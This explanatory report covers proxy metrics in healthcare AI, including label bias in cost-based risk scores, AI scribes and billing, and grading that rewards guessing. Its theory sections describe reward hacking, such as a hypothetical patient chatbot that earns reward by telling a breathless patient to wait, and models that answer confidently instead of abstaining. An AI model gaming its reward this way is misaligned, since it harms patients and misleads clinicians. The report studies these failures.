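# Proxy metrics in healthcare AI: how optimising for confidence, clinician time, portal engagement or coding completeness can cause harm

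## What a proxy metric is and how it comes to select a medical AI system

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. Medicine has many proxy metrics because no instrument measures a patient's health directly and the benefits of a good decision can take years to appear. Hospitals, insurers and software companies therefore count what their computers already store, such as admissions, minutes, messages, billing codes and dollars. Developers train healthcare artificial intelligence (AI) models on these counts, and hospitals use the same counts to compare products. A count can rise while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse, and optimising for the count makes this more likely, a pattern that economists call Goodhart's law.

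### Goal, label and reward

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to help keep people with heart failure well after they go home. Their health is the goal, but no database records it directly, so the hospital counts how many patients come back as emergencies within 30 days. That count is a proxy metric for their health, and a sensible one, because people who are getting worse often come back. But it misses patients who get worse at home and don't return, and it counts a patient who came back in time and got the right treatment as a failure.

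Suppose the hospital's developers train a model to predict which patients need a phone call from a nurse. They give it old records that show whether each patient was readmitted within 30 days. This recorded outcome is the label, so the model learns to predict readmission, which is not quite the same as illness. If patients who live far away come back less often than equally ill patients who live nearby, the model will score them as safer than they are and the nurse will phone other patients instead. This error is called label bias, and it occurs when the label departs from the goal more for some groups than for others.

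Suppose the developers also build a chatbot that writes to these patients, and train it by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, might be one point for each patient who stays out of hospital. The chatbot could earn points by helping people to take their tablets correctly, but also by persuading a breathless patient to wait until morning. The second would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving the goal, or while damaging it. Unlike a label, which determines what a model predicts, the reward shapes the chatbot's actions, and these can change how many patients go into hospital.

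### Four points at which a metric shapes a system

The heart-failure example covers two of the four points where a metric can enter, the training label and the reward. Labels matter wherever hospitals score patients by risk, as most American hospitals do. According to ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier.

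A proxy metric can also affect selection through a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule that developers and buyers use to choose between models. For example, two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 40, either giving no answer or responding that it does not know. The other guesses and gets about ten more right. If the benchmark counts only correct answers, the guessing model scores about 70 against 60, with no penalty for the 30 or so wrong answers it gave without indicating doubt. A benchmark that also scored calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right, could rank the abstaining model higher.

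The remaining point of selection comes after the developers have finished. A hospital compares products, buys one, adjusts its settings and templates, and later decides whether to renew the contract. The hospital needs a figure for each decision. If that figure is minutes saved or revenue per visit, products that do well on it stay in use and the others are dropped, even if nobody trained a model on minutes or revenue.

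*Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually open account of such a choice. McLeod Health, a nonprofit system of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, wanted an ambient AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In 2024 its physicians acted out 15 scripted visits in front of the vendors. A panel of 25 people from clinical, operational and billing departments then ranked the resulting notes on accuracy, billing quality and readability, without knowing which product had made them. One vendor took 45.2% of the points and another 34.9%. Both then demonstrated their software inside the hospital's record system. Nearly 20 physicians attended both sessions, and 90% of them preferred the vendor whose notes had ranked lower. Technical reviewers agreed, citing functions beyond the note, such as voice-guided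 help with billing and coding. McLeod cancelled a planned side-by-side trial and piloted the preferred product, tracking documentation time, visit coding, revenue, and the satisfaction of patients and clinicians.

Fit with the physicians' working day decided the second round, and patients gave their views through surveys, so it would be unfair to call this buying a billing tool. But the tool with the better-ranked notes lost, coding help was one of the reasons, and the pilot's key indicators included no health outcome. All of this could happen without any vendor training a model on billing.

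Tuning can work in the same direction. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of clinicians' online posts about scribes, participants described billing structures and productivity incentives as shaping how the software's notes are organised. Such posts show that some users face this pressure, but not how common it is. Competition between vendors adds to it. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in their *Policy brief* on scribes and coding, note that one company now gives its scribe away free, so vendors have to compete on what their products do after transcription, including how well a note supports higher billing codes. They quote a 2025 funding announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare advertised that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance".

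"The model was trained on billing" and "the hospital chose the model by its billing" are therefore separate claims. Proof of the first is in the developer's training data and reward design. A person can prove the second from tenders, contracts, dashboards and renewal decisions, without knowing how the model works.

### The metrics

Five metrics, or families of metrics, come up again and again in medical AI.

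| Metric | Goal it stands for | Where the number comes from | Why it is attractive | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Correct answers that a patient or clinician can act on | Share of questions with a definite answer; stated probabilities; ratings by users | Looks like competence and is cheap to score | Guesses pass for facts, and nobody orders the test that doubt would have prompted |
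| Clinician time | Less exhausted clinicians who attend to their patients | Time logs in the electronic record | Automatic, and easy to convert into money | Clinicians sign drafts they have barely read, or spend the saved minutes on extra visits |
| Portal engagement | Patients who understand their care and take part in it | Counts of logins, messages, opened results and time spent | Automatic, and available for every user | Anxiety over results read alone; fuller inboxes; neglect of people who stay offline |
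| Coding completeness | A full record and fair payment for the care of sick people | Share of billable conditions and services that appear as codes | Raises revenue, and real omissions are common | Inflated records, higher spending, diagnoses that no one treats |
| Cost or attendance | Need for care, or the likelihood of using it | Insurance claims and appointment records | Exists for nearly every patient, years back | People with poor access look healthy or unreliable, and the score repeats their disadvantage |

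The World Economic Forum's white paper *Meaningful Outcomes Determine the Winners of the Health AI Race* (2026) argues that health systems have invested without agreeing on the outcomes they want. *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026), a summary by its partner institution, LSE, uses the term "value inversion" for a pattern in which the best-demonstrated results, such as minutes saved, codes captured and appointments added, are those closest to the technology, while effects on patients' health go largely unmeasured. It attributes this to the tools being bought by people who do not bear the consequences of a bad purchase. This is a policy argument, not a survey of purchases, though McLeod's list of indicators fits it well.

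### How American billing turns a note into money

Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where the clinical note also justifies the bill. Under fee-for-service payment, which covers much private insurance as well as Original Medicare (the government-run programme, mainly for people over 65), the insurer pays clinicians for each visit or procedure. Clinicians bill office visits at one of five levels, from a brief contact at level 1 to highly complex decisions at level 5. The level depends on either the difficulty of the decisions or the total time spent that day, and the note has to support it. Most visits are billed at level 3 or 4. Before McLeod's pilot, the 23 clinicians whose data Frost and colleagues analysed billed on average 28.5% of their established patients' visits at level 3, 60.9% at level 4 and 7.1% at level 5. Small changes in documentation matter most at the step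 from level 3 to level 4. Frost and colleagues estimate that a shift of a few percentage points toward level 4 is worth $379 per clinician per month.

In the US, each billing code carries a number of relative value units (RVUs), which measure a clinician's billed work and help set payment. One component represents the clinician's work, and others cover practice expenses and malpractice insurance. Medicare adjusts the components for local costs and multiplies the total by a dollar amount. Many employers also tie doctors' salaries to the work component, so the same number can measure productivity, revenue and personal income.

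For inpatients, Medicare uses a different rule and pays hospitals per discharge, according to the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). A pneumonia patient with a documented serious complication falls into a higher-paid group than one without.

Private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, receive a fixed payment for each member, which the government adjusts by the member's risk score. The score depends partly on hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), groups of diagnoses that raise the payment. Dai and colleagues explain that fuller documentation brings money directly to clinicians and health systems under fee-for-service, while in Medicare Advantage the money goes first to the plan and reaches clinicians only if their contract with the plan shares it.

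Coding completeness is how fully the codes cover what the patient has and what the clinician did. Coding intensity is how severe or complex the billed codes make patients and visits appear. Intensity can rise because a tool adds long-standing conditions that busy clinicians often leave out, which makes the record more accurate. It can also rise through upcoding, which is billing a more severe or complex code than the patient's condition or care supports. The two look the same in a billing total, which is one reason insurers respond bluntly, with audits, automatic reductions of high-level claims and cuts to risk scores across the board.

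### Time logs and patient portals

Electronic record systems log what clinicians do in them, and hospitals use the logs to judge tools that promise to save time. McLeod took its figures from Epic, the largest US vendor of such systems. They included minutes in the note per appointment (a median of 2.8 before the pilot), the share of notes finished on the same day, and documentation outside working hours, which clinicians call "pajama time" (a median of 5.6 hours in four weeks). The logs record only activity in the software, so they miss the time a doctor spends in the corridor thinking about a patient, and a doctor who skims a draft looks more efficient than one who checks it. They also don't show how saved time was used. McLeod's leaders asked that any time saved be used to reduce evening work rather than to see more patients, yet visits by established patients rose by 8.5% during the pilot.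 The pilot had no control group, so it is unclear whether the scribe caused the increase.

The patient portal is the website or app where patients read results and notes and write to their clinicians. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*, drawing on a federal data brief, reports that in 2024 99% of American hospitals let patients view their health information, 95% let them read clinical notes and 92% offered secure messaging. Engagement is the measured use of the portal, such as logins, messages, opened results and time spent. It doesn't distinguish a patient who opened the same result nine times out of interest from one who did so out of fear.

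### What an ambient AI scribe does

At a visit with an AI scribe, the patient first agrees, usually aloud, to have the conversation recorded on a phone or other device. A large language model, the type of AI behind modern chatbots, turns the recording into a draft note under the usual headings (history, examination, assessment, plan) and leaves out the small talk. The draft appears in the electronic record, where the clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign it. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes one such visit in Pennsylvania, after which the patient could read the finished note on her portal at home.

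*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how human coders then read the signed note and assign billing codes for the insurance claim. Software that suggests codes to them is already widespread, and newer tools can assign codes without a human coder. An omission or invention in the draft can therefore carry over into the medical record and then the bill. Checking afterwards is hard because some products do not keep the recording, and GAO found few independent studies of accuracy.

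### How widely clinicians use these tools in 2026

Published figures for AI use range from about a seventh to more than two thirds, mostly because they measure different things. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice. The share using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes was 28%, up from 21% in 2024, and the share using it to draft replies to portal messages was 19%, up from 9%. These figures are self-reported, and the 28% includes use of documentation tools other than scribes.

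Adoption is higher when counted by institution. In a market-research survey of 120 US health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 68% had AI note-taking and 36% had AI coding. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic's record system had adopted an ambient tool or were installing one by June 2025. That study counted every hospital in an adopting system, even if the rollout had reached only some of them. The 1,744 adopters are a little over a quarter of all US hospitals, not counting any adopters that use other vendors. Epic has since begun selling its own scribe, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* reported in February 2026, so hospitals will judge an Epic product by time logs that Epic also supplies.

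Many clinicians who have an AI scribe don't use it much. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that only 32% of users ran the scribe in more than half of their visits. At Cleveland Clinic, Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* that 4,826 of 6,130 eligible clinicians used the scribe at least once. They also report use in 70% of eligible visits, but only among clinicians who had used it at least 50 times, which leaves out people who tried it and stopped. Several of the paper's authors work for the vendor, Ambience, whose contract set milestones for the number of clinicians brought on board, so adoption was itself a proxy metric there. Use looks lower outside the United States. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 14% of 1,003 British general practitioners said in August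 2025 that they used a scribe.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical work can show why optimising a proxy leads away from a goal under stated assumptions, but not how far this has happened in any hospital. The most direct evidence about training labels comes from audits, in which researchers compare how ill patients with the same risk score really were. Experimenters can change a language model's reward or scoring rule and hold everything else fixed, which gives good evidence of cause, though usually on test questions rather than patients. Randomised trials also give good evidence of cause for tools in clinics, but only for what a time log records. Surveys and message logs can show what portal users felt and how much they wrote, but a patient's worry may come from the illness rather than the portal. Insurance claims cover millions of visits and will show a shift in coding, but they rarely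 establish whether the patient had the condition. Contracts and internal messages are the best sources on what an organisation meant a metric to do, but they mostly become public through court and enforcement cases, which are a small sample skewed toward the worst conduct.

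## Theory: why a model optimised on a proxy departs from the goal

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the broader, better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version includes a reason for the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and its goal.

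Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a health board ranks surgeons by last year's death rate, the top group will include some excellent surgeons and some who had a lucky run of patients, so it will usually do less well the next year.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which people observed the link between the proxy and the goal. Among doctors who spend three to ten minutes on each note, the faster ones may well have better software, but if a note takes ten seconds, nobody has read the draft.

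Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric without changing what made it correlate with the goal. Patients who understand their illness may log in to the portal more often because people who are keen to manage their health tend both to learn about their illness and to use the portal. A hospital that sends daily reminders will get more logins but may not improve patients' understanding.

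Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. If the government pays a health plan more for each serious diagnosis, the plan can earn money by searching old records for diagnoses that nobody is treating. Manheim and Garrabrant link such cases to the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes.

Noise and extreme values cause problems even when a hospital only chooses among finished products. Critics have questioned how well the four mechanisms belong together. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about regression. The second objection has some merit, because noise makes a proxy disappointing, while the other mechanisms can make it harmful.

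Each of the four calculations below is an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

### Calculation 1: the best of ten on a noisy metric

A hospital tries out ten AI scribes and scores their notes. Each tool's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Scores are measured in standard deviations of quality, with the average tool at zero.

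A hospital might choose the highest-scoring of ten AI tools, where each score is the tool's quality plus random error, and the two vary independently along bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Because variances add, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner scores on average about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 above the mean. Only half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so on average half of the winner's lead (1.09) is quality and the rest is luck. With a perfect measure, the hospital would have chosen a tool with an average quality of 1.54.

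The gap between the winning tool's score and its quality widens as the hospital compares more candidates. The top scorer among a hundred tools scores about 3.55 and has a quality of about 1.77, so the shortfall grows from 1.09 to 1.77 even though the hospital gets a better tool. This kind of luck can easily affect small trials. McLeod Health's panel, for instance, ranked notes from only 15 scripted visits.

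Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both claims are right. A buyer who knows the size of the error can halve the winner's score to get an accurate expectation, but halving every score doesn't change the ranking. The correction therefore prevents disappointment but doesn't help the buyer find a better tool.

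Choosing the highest-scoring tool can stop helping if the metric's errors are occasionally huge. Suppose the hospital scores the notes with software that mistakenly gives one of the ten tools ten extra points for repeating each finding under three headings. That tool almost always wins, but its average quality is zero, no better than that of a tool picked at random. If the repetition also makes notes harder to use, the hospital ends up with a worse tool than a random choice would have given it on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the useless outcome weak Goodhart and the harmful one strong Goodhart. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur.

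### Calculation 2: a label that depends on access to care

A health system offers extra nursing support to patients whose predicted cost for the coming year is at least 8. Cost equals need multiplied by access, the share of needed care that a patient gets. Ann has access of 1.0, and Beth, who works shifts and lives far from a clinic, has access of 0.7.

Ann qualifies when her need reaches 8, but Beth's need must reach 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4. Beth must therefore be 43% sicker than Ann to get the same help.

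Predicting cost more accurately can make this problem worse. If Ann's need is 8 and Beth's is 10, their costs are 8 and 7. A perfect cost model predicts those costs, so Ann is admitted and Beth is turned away. A crude model with no data on access might instead multiply everyone's need by 0.85, predicting 6.8 for Ann and 8.5 for Beth. These predictions are off by 1.2 and 1.5, but they correctly rank Beth as the sicker woman. If the developers then add postcodes and past bills, the model can infer who has poor access, which improves its cost predictions but worsens its ranking by need.

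Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version. In their simplest case, developers should leave a variable out of a model if, among people who are alike on every other variable in the model, it rises with the label and falls with the goal, or the reverse. Access to care can easily fit this pattern. Of two patients with the same bills last year, the one who struggles to get appointments is probably sicker, because it took more illness to run up those bills. She will also probably cost less next year.

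They tested this on a synthetic copy of the patient data behind a well-known audit of a cost-based risk score. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that excluded past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the 128-predictor model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. This is only one dataset, but it shows that the effect can occur in realistic medical records as well as in theory.

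Label bias can also arise when every label is correct. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes models that researchers trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The records were accurate. Patients with asthma died less often because doctors knew the danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Tal argues that doctors want to know what would happen to different patients under the same treatment, which records of actual outcomes don't directly show.

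Cost has a related defect. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise her costs while improving her health. A hospital that judged the programme by cost would then wrongly count it as a failure.

### Calculation 3: a grading rule that pays for guesses

On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, a language model with a 0.3 chance of being right about a drug dose scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Guessing would still have the higher average score if the chance were one in a hundred.

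In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a grading scheme marks answers right or wrong and gives nothing for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. The team, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, then looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance. None is specifically medical.

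Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let each wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to earn

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t).

Multiplying by (1−t), which is positive, leaves p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, with these results:

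| Chance of being right | Average score, accuracy only | Average score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

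The newer paper also has evidence that accuracy scoring can favour models that make more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered more than three quarters incorrectly, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors. The researchers also had four leading models from different companies answer each question twice and abstain if their two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

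They trace errors to the first stage of training as well as to grading. In that stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which is itself a proxy for telling the truth. For a simplified setting with error-free text, they prove that the share of arbitrary facts the model gets wrong after this stage will be at least roughly the share that appears only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of them. A side effect described in a single case report might be a medical equivalent.

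The penalty rule is limited in medicine because it applies the same penalty to every wrong answer to a question, although a tenfold overdose can do far more harm than a slightly early follow-up date. Kalai and his co-authors accept that the right penalty depends on the use. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering should be 0.9, but someone has to decide on that ratio. The rule also helps only if the model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right.

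### Calculation 4: seconds counted, errors left out

A hospital compares two tools that draft replies to patients' messages. Swift saves clinicians 90 seconds per message. Steady saves 60, because it highlights doubtful passages, which clinicians stop to check. Clinicians miss three serious errors in every thousand messages with Swift and one with Steady.

Per thousand messages, Swift saves clinicians 25 hours and Steady saves about 16.7. The hospital's dashboard shows only time, so the hospital buys Swift. Over those thousand messages, Swift saves 8 hours 20 minutes more than Steady but lets through two more errors. Choosing it is worthwhile only if each extra error does less harm than the loss of 4 hours 10 minutes of clinicians' time. A wrong dose that puts someone in hospital does far more harm than that.

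The hospital left the second quantity out altogether, so measuring time more accurately would not help. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases in which people care about more than the outcome a model predicts. The pressure also affects developers. The makers of Steady can win the next contract by removing the highlights, even though the highlights are why its users catch more errors.

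Economists who study pay call this a multitask problem. If an employer can measure one part of a job and not another, a strong bonus for the measured part draws effort away from the rest, and a flat salary may get better work overall. The hospital could similarly treat time as a minimum requirement, say 45 seconds per message, and use other criteria to choose among the tools that meet it. Both tools would meet it, and the hospital would then have a reason to start counting errors.

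### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies are available, a policy being the rule by which a system chooses its actions. If the system may use any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only in the trivial cases where one of the two rewards is the same whatever the system does, or where the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

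An invented triage chatbot shows why the condition is so strict. For a certain group of patients it can give three kinds of advice, with these average values:

| Advice | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Book an appointment | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the emergency department | 9 | 2 |
| Wait at home | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three kinds of advice correctly, so if the chatbot must give everyone the same advice, a higher proxy reward always means a higher true reward. But the chatbot could also give different patients different advice. If it moves from sending everyone to the emergency department to booking appointments for half and telling the other half to wait at home, the proxy reward rises from 2 to 5 and the true reward falls from 9 to 5. This happens because the proxy gets the differences between the rewards wrong, and those differences matter once the chatbot can mix its advice.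 Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the choice is limited to a finite list of policies.

Their test is strict because a proxy fails if any possible change in policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The triage proxy fails even though maximising it would lead the chatbot to book appointments for everyone, which is also the best policy for the patients. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what most people mean by harm. It starts from a reference policy, such as current practice, under which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition the triage proxy is not hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and notes that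 it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It suits hospitals because it can show whether patients do worse than before, but a hospital can apply it only if it recorded how patients were doing before the system arrived.

### Pushing harder on a learned reward

Developers often cannot write down a reward for something like a good answer, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for people's preferences, which are themselves a proxy for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of how far one can optimise such a reward, compares the learned reward with a separate "gold" score that stands in for the goal. One of its examples is answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for a high reward then produces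 longer answers that are no better. A medical chatbot could learn to add paragraphs of general advice in the same way.

The paper is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to how much optimisation is safe. Its models were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, and it warns that its scaling laws may break down for models that can. Later work has focused on separating harmful from harmless cases of proxy optimisation. It includes El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result on large errors and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which distinguishes a benign form. *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) treats the role of causality as a central question that earlier formal work left open.

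### Every measurement is a proxy

A sceptic can reply that this argument applies too broadly. Blood pressure is only a proxy for the risk of a stroke, and temperature is only a proxy for infection, but doctors act on both every day and patients are better off for it. If every proxy failed under optimisation, medicine could not use numbers at all.

The mathematics supports much of this reply. In calculation 1, the noisy score still gave the hospital about 71% of the improvement that a perfect measure would have brought. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if a label differs from the goal only by random noise, unrelated to anything the model knows about the patient, adding information brings predictions closer to the goal. Hospital bills would be a good label if they varied randomly around patients' needs, but Beth's bills are low for a reason that a model can detect.

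The reply is also stronger for buying than for training. A hospital comparing three finished products could check each one against the goal. Reinforcement learning searches an enormous number of possible behaviours, so it is more likely to find one that earns reward by mistake. A short list still doesn't guarantee a good choice, since the hospital in calculation 4 chose wrongly from a list of two.

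To judge a proxy, we need to know where its errors come from and whether the people or software optimising it can increase them. A patient's temperature reading has small errors, and no one gains from inflating it. With a count of billed diagnoses, whoever enters the codes can increase the error by typing in more diagnoses, and is often paid to do so.

### The size of the harm

The size of each of these effects depends on the numbers used. If the errors in calculation 1 had a ninth of the variance of quality, the winning tool would have a quality of 1.46 instead of 1.09, close to the 1.54 of a perfect choice. If Beth's access were 0.95, she would qualify at a need of 8.4, and few people would notice the difference. If Swift let through only one more error per thousand messages than Steady, the purchase would be a mistake only if avoiding one error were worth more than eight hours of clinicians'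 time. Somebody has to measure the access gap between two groups of patients and the number of errors that clinicians miss in a draft, because these can't be derived from theory.

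## Audits of risk scores trained on cost, attendance and length of stay

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured such an access gap in the records of nearly 50,000 patients. It audited a commercial risk score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Outside researchers can seldom do such audits because developers keep their models and training data private, but this team had the score's inputs, outputs and label, and medical records showing how ill each patient turned out to be.

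### How hospitals used the score

The score helped select patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year.

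The hospital in the audit scored its patients once a year, using age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer had deliberately left out race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Primary care doctors received further information on those above the 55th and considered whether to enrol them.

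The score's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but its developer trained it to predict total medical spending in the coming year. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores, including this one, it also judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A hospital that relied on that comparison would have chosen a product using the same metric the developer had trained it on.

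### Equal scores, unequal illness

The audit covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. At each score, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the two groups' average number of active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8.

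A count of diagnoses treats mild and severe diabetes alike, so the team also compared blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. The team also ran checks to rule out that the programme had changed these measurements enough to distort the comparison.

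At the median risk score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups, and a developer who checked it only against cost, its training label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

The explanation is the same as in the earlier example of Ann and Beth. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year. The difference is $1,144 when the specific conditions are also the same. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist appointments, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. The study suggests that transport, work and childcare may contribute, as may discrimination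 and mistrust in the health system. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model achieved this increase, which is the audit's most quoted result. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the following year, which a model has to predict.

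### Changing the label

A more realistic test is to train new models on different labels. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three in the same way, on two thirds of their data, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows the share of all costs and conditions found in the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and how many of those patients were Black.

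| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences in performance were modest. The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the third, yet a developer choosing among these labels by predictive accuracy alone could have thought the choice unimportant.

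In this dataset, total cost was the wrong label even for a hospital whose only aim was to save money. The programmes are partly meant to save money, and the paper accepts that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. An insurer setting next year's budget, for example, needs to know what patients will cost, whether or not the spending reflects their needs. But according to the paper, care management programmes save money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. The cost that a hospital can hope to reduce is therefore avoidable cost. The model trained to predict avoidable cost found more of it than the total-cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%), and its highest-scoring group included about 50% more Black patients.

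### What doctors did with the score

Most enrolment decisions went through a primary care doctor, so doctors could have corrected the score. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, but the researchers found that this difference was not statistically significant. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

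The audit is good evidence that patients with the same score were not equally ill, and that few of the patients the score missed entered the programme another way. It does not measure how much health they lost. Using studies of other patients, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that the gap in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in deaths from all causes, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference. These figures indicate how much more dangerous the Black patients' illnesses were, not how many people died because of the score. To estimate that, researchers would need to know what the programme would have done for the people it left out. If it prevented one emergency admission for every ten people enrolled, the score caused serious harm, whereas if it prevented none, the disparity was unfair but did not harm anyone's health.

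### What happened to the score

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The two teams then kept the same predictors and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They agreed to keep working together, without payment, on a version for general use.

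That single change produced a large improvement and required no new statistical technique. But the result comes from the manufacturer's development data and covers one measure of bias. It does not show how any later version performed in hospitals.

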